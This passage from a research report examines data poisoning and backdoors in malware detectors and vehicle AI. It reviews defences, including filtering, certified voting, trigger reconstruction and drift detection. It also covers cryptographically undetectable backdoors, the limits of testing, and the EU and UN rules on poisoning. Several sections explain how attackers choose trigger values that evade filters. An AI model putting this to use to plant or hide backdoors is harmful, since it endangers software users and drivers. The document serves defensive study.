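The other filters did much worse. Severi and colleagues set the spectral filter to remove the 15% of benign-labelled files with the highest scores. It caught 962 of the 6,000 poisoned files, hardly more than the 900 or so that removing 15% at random would have caught. Against common values, clustering removed 38% of the harmless files but only 27% of the poisoned ones, which is worse than chance.

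No filter worked against poisoned files with common values. The results were similar for the neural network, where the isolation forest caught all 6,000 poisoned files with rare values but only 175 with common ones. The hidden attack was weak, though, and both detectors still caught more than 80% of the malware carrying its trigger.

### Hidden triggers that also work

That comfort may no longer be justified. In October 2026, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues showed in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* that an attacker can make the common values much more effective by choosing which files to poison. They kept the trigger's features fixed and compared ways of choosing the values.

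Their main experiment used 120,000 files from the 2018 version of EMBER, half of them malicious, and a LightGBM tree ensemble. The poisoning rate was 1%, nominally 1,200 files. The researchers chose harmless files that were close to malware by a distance measure and added the trigger to their feature vectors. They then ran an isolation forest on the 32 most important features and set it to flag 2% of the files. This favored the defender, because the filter could flag twice as many files as the attacker had poisoned.

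They repeated the experiment with 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024. The table shows the average attack success rate without filtering and the share of poisoned files that the isolation forest flagged.

| How the attacker chose the values | Success, 2018 data | Flagged, 2018 data | Success, 2024 data | Flagged, 2024 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.94% | 100% | 99.14% | 100% |
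| Combinations copied from benign files | 86.86% | 0% | 72.34% | 2.57% |
| Values at the 95th percentile | 93.74% | 6.33% | 92.73% | 29.09% |
| Values with little influence that occur together | 79.33% | 1.13% | 98.85% | 10.34% |

Rare values produced the most successful attacks, but an isolation forest would have removed all of those files before training, leaving no backdoor. The filter missed every poisoned file in the 2018 data when the attack used copied combinations, though these attacks succeeded less often.

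The choice of files made a large difference. When the researchers picked harmless files at random, copied combinations succeeded 46.87% of the time on the 2018 data and 7.24% on the 2024 data. Even rare values succeeded only 15.74% of the time on the 2024 data. An attacker who can't measure which harmless programs resemble malware may therefore have little success against a detector trained on recent files.

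Clustering and spectral signatures showed the same pattern. Spectral signatures found between 58.71% and 97.67% of the poison for two of the more conspicuous kinds of trigger, while removing only 2% of the files, but found less than 10% for two of the less conspicuous kinds. They did much better than in Severi and colleagues' tests, possibly because Utomo and colleagues first put the features on a common scale. Without this step, features with large numbers can dominate the calculation.

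The researchers edited feature vectors instead of real programs, tested only one type of detector and ran each experiment three times. Some averages are also uncertain. The 72.34% average for copied combinations, for example, had a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points. The experiments show that a filter's performance against one trigger is a poor guide to its performance against another, but they don't establish how often a real attack would succeed.

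### Limiting what a few examples can do

A company can also accept that some poisoned data will get through and train its model so that a small amount can't change the model's answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to prove this for individual inputs.

The company divides its training set into $k$ separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's contents, so adding one example can't move any others to a different part. The $k$ models then vote on each new input.

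An added example enters only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the number of added examples that can't change the answer is therefore

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The value of $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

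Suppose 250 models vote 180 to 70 that a file is malicious. The bound is 55 changes to the training set if ties count as malicious and 54 if they count as benign, because 55 changed votes would produce a tie at 125. Adding or removing an example counts as one change. Altering an example counts as two, since it may move from one model's part of the training set to another's.

The guarantee makes no assumptions about the poison's appearance, so a better disguise doesn't help the attacker. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool the models without poisoning. A trigger that would is a form of evasion, which the paper leaves as a separate problem. The guarantee is only that the answer wouldn't change, so the answer may still be wrong.

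Protecting against many poisoned files requires many models, because the bound can't exceed $k/2$ even if all $k$ models agree. To protect a training set of 600,000 files against the 6,000 poisoned ones in Severi and colleagues' attack, a company would need about 12,000 models, each trained on only 50 files. Those models would probably be too inaccurate to agree often.

Levine and Feizi's own results on 39,209 German road-sign images in 43 classes show this drawback. With 50 models, accuracy was 89.2%, and for at least half of the test images, adding or removing 20 training examples could not change the correct answer. With 100 models, each model had only about nine training images per class. The models disagreed so often that accuracy fell to 55.9% and the guarantee fell to four examples.

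The method is more promising against attacks that need few files. Blocking Tian and colleagues' 30 poisoned files would take a margin of about 60 votes, such as 155 to 95 among 250 models. Each model could still train on 2,400 of the 600,000 files. But models trained on so few files might not detect malware well enough, and running 250 of them on a customer's computer might be too slow.

If an attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images without their labels, then learn from the labels in its own part of the data. This would suit a car company that trusts its recordings but not the contractor who labels them. On the road signs, 400 models reached 95.8% accuracy, and for at least half of the images they gave a correct answer that 176 false labels couldn't change.

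*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger guarantees by assigning each example to several models in a structured way, so that their training sets overlap. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defence can guarantee. If this unproven conjecture is right, voting methods such as Finite Aggregation are already within a constant factor of the limit when they use the most data-efficient learning algorithm, and further progress would depend mainly on models that learn from less data rather than on better voting.

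Car controllers are simple enough to allow a different kind of guarantee. Burbano and colleagues, whose poisoned cruise control overreacted to one driving rhythm, also designed two defences. They tuned the simpler controller with an added penalty, a technique called regularisation. They tuned LQR to perform well on the recorded data while limiting how much it could amplify any rhythm. That limit had to hold for every alteration of the data up to a chosen size. There are infinitely many such alterations, but they proved that a computer could cover them all in one manageable calculation. With this defence, poisoned data no longer led to crashes in their simulations. Engineers still have to guess how large an alteration to guard against.

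### Inspecting a finished model

A company that obtains a model from someone else may have no training data to filter. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, instead tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible answer $t$, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model $f$ give that answer for every clean image $x$. It minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m) \odot x + m \odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1,$$

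where the mask $m$ determines which pixels change, $p$ is the pattern that replaces them, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model gives the answer $t$, and the last term keeps the mask small. Turning every road sign into a speed limit would normally take a large change. If a few pixels are enough for that answer but for no other, they may be the trigger.

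This comparison needs several classes. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask size is much further from the median than is typical for the masks. A malware detector has only two classes, so both masks are always equally far from the median and neither can be flagged. Changing file features independently, as if they were pixels, may also produce a combination that no real program could have. Even a small trigger that works isn't proof of poisoning, since Zhang and colleagues found short instruction patterns that fooled clean models.

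A defender can try to remove a backdoor by pruning the network, without identifying the trigger. The defender runs clean examples through the network and records how active each neuron is. Neurons that stay inactive may respond only to the trigger, so the defender removes the least active ones until accuracy on clean examples begins to fall. Fine-tuning on clean data then restores some of the lost accuracy and may weaken any remaining backdoor. Pruning fails if the same neurons respond to both ordinary inputs and the trigger, and it doesn't apply to decision trees.

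#### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Some backdoors may be impossible to find in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) constructs two kinds, both based on standard cryptographic assumptions.

One backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. A defender who can only submit inputs and observe the answers would have to forge a signature to activate the backdoor. Someone who could read the model's code or weights might notice the check.

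The other construction is undetectable even to a defender who can examine the weights and all the training data. It works only for certain models that pass their inputs through randomly chosen features, and the attacker has to tamper with the random choices made during training. An untrusted company hired to train a model could do this, which should worry its customers, but an attacker who can only submit files to VirusTotal could not.

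Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, examines whether a data poisoner could achieve something similar. The argument concerns altered-label attacks in which the rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels. Let $S$ be the attacker's labelled examples and let $B$ check whether the backdoor activates. Then

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

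is a procedure that learns the attacker's rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind could run the same training and recover the rule about equally well. If the rule were too hard for any practical procedure to learn, the attacker couldn't have taught it to the model either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with triggers made of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, the backdoor activated if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the hard version, the rule depended on a sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, and both sides did no better than guessing.

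This is encouraging, but it assumes that the defender has the model and enough representative examples with and without the trigger. In practice, finding triggered examples may be the hardest part. Kaneko also tried generating them with an existing trigger-reconstruction tool, which worked well when the trigger was one or two text strings but usually failed when ten strings had to appear together. The proof doesn't cover clean-label attacks, the most realistic attacks on malware detectors, in which the attacker teaches the model the rule by choosing which files to include instead of by changing their labels.

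### Watching inputs and retraining safely

Companies often use drift detectors to find new files that differ from the training data, then have analysts check them and add them to the next training set. But a poisoned file may also differ from that data, so the detector could select it for training.

Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, tried to distinguish malware carrying a trigger from new kinds of harmless files by adding noise. They assumed the worst case, in which the current model already had a backdoor. If malware gets through only because it carries a trigger, noise that damages the trigger should change the model's verdict. The verdict on a new kind of harmless file doesn't depend on any single pattern in this way, so it should be more stable.

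The method replaces a growing number of an input's important features with values from random training examples. At each noise level $q$, it calculates the average malware output $L(q)$ and the percentage change

$$100 \times \left|\frac{L(q) - L(0)}{L(0)}\right|.$$

In one test on network traffic, the researchers left Gmail traffic out of the training data so that it would look new to the model. After they replaced 100 features, the average output changed by about 225% for poisoned traffic, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. A threshold between 140% and 160% worked best across their models. The Gmail average falls within that range, so some new but harmless traffic could still cause false alarms.

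Existing tools had more trouble when the data included both poisoned samples and new kinds of samples. DUBIOUS, an earlier noise-based method, detected 96% of the poisoned traffic but misclassified 32% of all inputs, mostly by flagging harmless traffic. Its error rate rose to 72% when the new traffic came from Gmail. CADE, a drift detector, couldn't reliably separate poisoned Android apps from new malware families.

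The noise method worked on Android apps too, but the researchers tested each app 10,000 times at every noise level. Running that many tests might be practical for files awaiting retraining, but not for a detector that must respond within milliseconds. The apps were also from 2015 and 2016.

Drift detectors can still hinder an attacker. Yang and colleagues' 2026 comparison of evasion and poisoning included tests of malware classifiers combined with drift detectors. In the main test on Windows programs, analysts examined the 500 most unusual of 6,212 new files, or about 8%, and blocked any malware among them. The attacker therefore had to fool the classifier and also keep the malware out of those 500 files.

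Adding more poisoned files sometimes made this combined attack less successful. CADE compresses each file with an autoencoder and flags it as unusual if its compressed form is far from the centre of every known class. The compressed forms have to be distinct enough for the autoencoder to reconstruct the files. As the attacker added more poisoned files, there wasn't enough room for them near the centre of the benign class, so the autoencoder placed files with the trigger further away, where CADE was more likely to flag them.

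Larger changes to the malware could backfire against CADE for a similar reason. They worked better against Transcendent, which measures distance from the boundary between the classes, because a file far from the benign centre can also be far from the boundary and so look clearly benign. An attacker who knew which detector the company used could adjust the attack to it. The company could make such adjustments less useful by using a different detector or having enough analysts to check more files.

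### Whether the published defences would hold up

Researchers have given many defences only easy tests. In Abad and colleagues' review, about 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, while only about 20% used the much harder ImageNet. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and tries to get around it. Testing against such attackers matters because, in Utomo and colleagues' experiments, changing only the trigger's values reduced the isolation forest's detection rate from 100% to zero.

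Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence took to run. Abad and colleagues' own experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, and several defences did not finish within ten hours on larger data sets.

In a test of 15 defences against five attacks, success on one data set often didn't carry over to another. On ImageNet, a data-filtering method called Metasift was the only defence that nearly eliminated the backdoors while keeping clean accuracy high. On CIFAR-100, which has smaller images, it left models with a clean accuracy of only 12.6% even when there was no poison. With spectral signatures, another defence, attacks on CIFAR-100 still succeeded 79.6% of the time on average at a 5% poisoning rate. Tools that inspect finished models, including Neural Cleanse, could detect some simple backdoors but missed Narcissus, a successful clean-label attack.

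All of these experiments used images and ran each defence with its default settings. Tuning would probably have improved some defences, but a company would have to tune them without knowing which attack to expect.

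## What testing can prove and what the law requires

A company that can't be sure its defences will stop an unknown attack might fall back on testing the finished model with a very large number of ordinary inputs. This rarely reveals a backdoor with an uncommon trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in a share $p$ of inputs, a test of $n$ independent inputs misses it completely with probability

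$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the probability $p$ that a file contains the trigger is one in ten million, a test set of 240,000 files has about a 97.6% chance of not including the trigger at all. The company would need roughly $3/p$ files, or 30 million, for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

Even then, one more missed file would be hard to notice. If half of the 240,000 files were malicious, a detector as accurate as Severi and colleagues' unpoisoned tree ensemble would miss about 2,000 of them.

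Developers often test a model on part of the data they collected, so some of the poison can end up in the test set. If an attacker gets 30 files into the collection and the developers hold back a fifth of it for testing, about six of those files will be in the test set. The detector will probably classify them correctly in a clean-label attack, while in an altered-label attack the backdoored model's wrong answers match the false labels and count as right. Either way, the poison can slightly improve the score.

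Trying every possible trigger isn't feasible either. There are about $2 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose eight of the 2,351 features in the first EMBER data set, before choosing any values for them.

Testing is more useful against careless attackers, whose triggers can occur in ordinary traffic. Chen and colleagues used a simultaneous pass as a trigger. Such passes made up 0.13% of passes in real traffic, so a sample of about 2,300 recorded passes would have a 95% chance of including one.

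### Why miles driven don't settle the question

If a particular kind of failure never happens in $n$ independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about $3/n$. If one kind of crash had never happened in Waymo's 270 million driverless miles, for example, its rate would probably be below about one per 90 million miles. This assumes that the software and driving conditions stayed the same over those miles, which they did not.

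This reasoning works for failures that happen by chance, but not for a failure that someone chooses to cause. Let $q$ be the share of situations that contain the trigger, $e$ the failure rate without it and $s$ the failure rate with it. The overall failure rate is

$$f = (1-q)e + qs.$$

In ordinary driving $q$ is close to zero, so $f$ is almost the same whether $s$ is 0% or 100%. If the trigger appeared by chance once in a billion miles on average, a fleet driving 270 million miles would have a 76% chance of never encountering it. An attacker who brings the trigger to a car raises $q$ to 1 for that car, and its failure rate becomes $s$, which the earlier miles did not measure.

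The attacker also chooses where and when to use the trigger, so a fleet's average performance is a poor guide to how the car would cope on a wet bend with a lorry close behind it.

### What a developer could show instead

A developer could combine several kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that supports each claim about a system. None of this evidence proves that a model has no backdoor, but each kind can rule out some ways of planting one.

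The developer could record where each training example came from, when it arrived and who or what labelled it, along with a cryptographic hash of it. If the model stops making a suspicious error when it is retrained without a suspect source's examples, that is good evidence that the source caused the error. The guarantees from voting models depend on an assumption about how many examples one attacker could have added, and these records also help to justify that assumption.

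If training is repeatable, an outside examiner can run the recorded code on the recorded data and check that the result matches the model on sale. A match makes it unlikely that someone added undeclared data or changed the parameters afterwards. One of the undetectable backdoors requires a dishonest contractor to tamper with the random numbers used in training, which the examiner can prevent by supplying them. However, retraining would reproduce any backdoor caused by poison in the recorded data, so the models would still match. Exact matches can also be difficult because processors working in parallel may round numbers differently from run to run, and a large driving network may be too expensive to train twice.

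The developer could also pay a separate team to plant backdoors in copies of the training set and see whether the company's ordinary checks find them. If the checks found all 20 of 20 planted backdoors, the true miss rate for backdoors of that kind would probably be below 14%, because

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

A check that catches one poisoning attack can miss a similar one. Utomo and colleagues reduced an isolation forest's detection rate from 100% to zero by choosing different trigger values. The testing team should therefore know how the checks work and try to get past them. Its work also gives the developer a measured attack success rate, which ordinary testing can't provide.

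Finally, the developer could show that one wrong output can do only limited harm. If a backdoor gets every triggered file past the first detector, but a second detector stops 90% of them when they run, only 10% of the files succeed. This works only if the second detector doesn't share the backdoor, so the developer would have to show that the two learned from different data or labels. For a car, engineers could run closed-loop tests in which they feed in wrong outputs from one network and measure whether the in-vehicle safeguards prevent a crash. They don't need to know the trigger, since they can assume that some network has failed in the worst way.

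### Which rules mention poisoning

The law requires some of this evidence but rarely mentions poisoning explicitly. The table lists the main rules, standards and guidance as of October 2026.

| Rule or document | Names data poisoning? | Whom it binds | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Providers of high-risk AI systems, but not carmakers directly | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
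| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Not in its essential security requirements | Manufacturers of software and connected devices, including antivirus products | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Not in its list of threats | Vehicle manufacturers, in countries that apply it | January 2021, and July 2022 for new vehicle types |
| UN Regulation 185 (draft) | Main duties are general | Manufacturers of automated vehicles, in countries that apply it | Late January 2027 at the earliest |
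| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not in its published scope | Nobody by itself | Published December 2024 |
| NIST taxonomy | Yes | Nobody | Published March 2025 |
| Joint guidance on AI data security | Yes | Nobody | Published May 2025 |

### Binding rules for software

The clearest legal duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that manipulate the training data. The same paragraph covers tampering with pretrained components ("model poisoning"). NIST uses that term for changing a model's parameters directly, so a company should check which meaning a contract or auditor intends.

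The duty is flexible, because providers need these measures only "where appropriate" and the technical solutions must suit the risks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets Article 15 as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and draws on machine-learning research to discuss the difficulty of applying it. The article also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, and providers to state their system's accuracy in its instructions. Neither provision would expose a backdoor, and a provider could truthfully report 99% accuracy for a backdoored model.

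Article 10 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage how they collect training data and where the data come from. This is close to the first kind of evidence described above.

The EU has postponed these duties. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

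Most malware detectors will probably remain outside Article 15 even then. Annex III includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's explanatory introduction excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. Annex III doesn't list reverse-engineering tools.

The Cyber Resilience Act affects antivirus companies more directly. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, and lists software that searches for, removes or quarantines malware among its "important" products. Manufacturers of these products can assess their own compliance only if they follow recognised standards or certification schemes. Otherwise, they must involve an outside body.

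The Act's essential requirements include protecting the integrity of data and programs, limiting the ways an attacker can get in, and fixing vulnerabilities. A manufacturer must also list the software components in its product, but this list need not cover training data. A poisoned detector could contain only approved software and still have a backdoor.

The reporting duties may matter more in practice. A manufacturer has to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough that a learned backdoor would probably count. But the 24 hours start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack, which may never happen.

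### Binding rules for vehicles

Cars are largely outside both of these EU laws. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes vehicles covered by the European Union's general vehicle safety regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019). Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars because the Act groups them with products that have their own approval systems. The AI Act did amend the vehicle safety regulation, so the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in automated vehicles. Article 15 could therefore affect carmakers through later legislation. The current technical rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), were first adopted two years before the AI Act.

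For now, the main cybersecurity duties come from *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). A manufacturer must have its system for managing cyber risks certified before it can get a vehicle type approved. The certificate is valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must also assess the risks to the vehicle, manage those that come from suppliers, test its security measures and, at least once a year, report on attacks.

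The regulation's long list of threats that every manufacturer must consider doesn't include poisoned training data. The closest entries are software manipulated before an update, and hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack". Either could describe a car running a backdoored network, but an engineer reading them would more likely think of tampered program code.

The assessment must cover "any other relevant risk", so a manufacturer can't ignore poisoning just because it isn't listed. The duty to manage suppliers and service providers would reasonably extend to a company that labels driving data. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a staged road scene, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and someone who places two traffic cones beside a road hasn't touched any component. The approval authority relies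 on document checks and sample tests aimed mainly at the risks the manufacturer rated as high, so it may not test for poisoning if the manufacturer never considered it.

The newer UN rules deal with automated driving itself. They cover systems at Level 3 and above, where the car drives itself in some conditions without constant supervision, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Tesla's supervised Level 2 system would therefore be outside them. Manufacturers must show that the automated system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

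They do this mostly through a safety case (an assurance case about safety) rather than fixed pass-or-fail tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists the other main duties, including an audited safety management system, monitoring of cars in service, recording of driving data, and evidence that simulations and track tests are credible. None of these is specific to poisoning, but the evidence about simulations could help expose a simulator distorted by poisoned recordings.

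A UN forum has adopted global rules for driverless vehicles, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June, but the binding version, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft. It becomes law six months after that date unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. Guidance on interpreting the rules is also unfinished and may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

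The United States, where Waymo and Tesla run their driverless services, isn't part of that agreement, so neither UN regulation binds manufacturers there. A parallel global text on automated driving exists for such countries, but they have to write it into their own law. China's representative said at a meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the country is preparing a national regulation based on a draft of that text, but with more detailed requirements.

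### Voluntary standards and guidance

ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults, so it is mainly about accidents rather than attacks. Many of its provisions could still help against poisoning, particularly those on managing data sets carefully and making an assurance argument for the AI system. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle cybersecurity. If a company assigned the two standards to separate teams, both could easily overlook poisoning, because it is an attack that produces what looks like a badly trained model.

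Vassilev and colleagues' NIST taxonomy defines the main kinds of poisoning and describes possible defences and their limitations, but it sets no pass mark and nobody has to follow it. It is mainly useful for helping a developer, customer and auditor agree on which attacks an assurance case should cover.

*AI Data Security* is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, other American agencies, and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It lists maliciously modified data as one of three main risks, alongside the data supply chain and drift. It recommends tracking where data come from, keeping signed records that nobody can alter without detection, and checking hashes before training. These measures would help against split-view poisoning, but not against the clean-label attacks on malware detectors.

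More specific guidance for cars is being drafted. The proposal to set up a UN working group on AI in vehicles, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, warned that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI features. The group's draft catalogue from April 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists 23 risks across the life of an AI system, including data poisoning, and links them to relevant parts of ISO/PAS 8800, the AI Act and other frameworks. An approval authority could use it to ask a manufacturer about poisoning. But the catalogue won't create duties of its own, and the group has until June 2027 to submit a formal version, according to the GlobalAutoRegs record of its July meeting.
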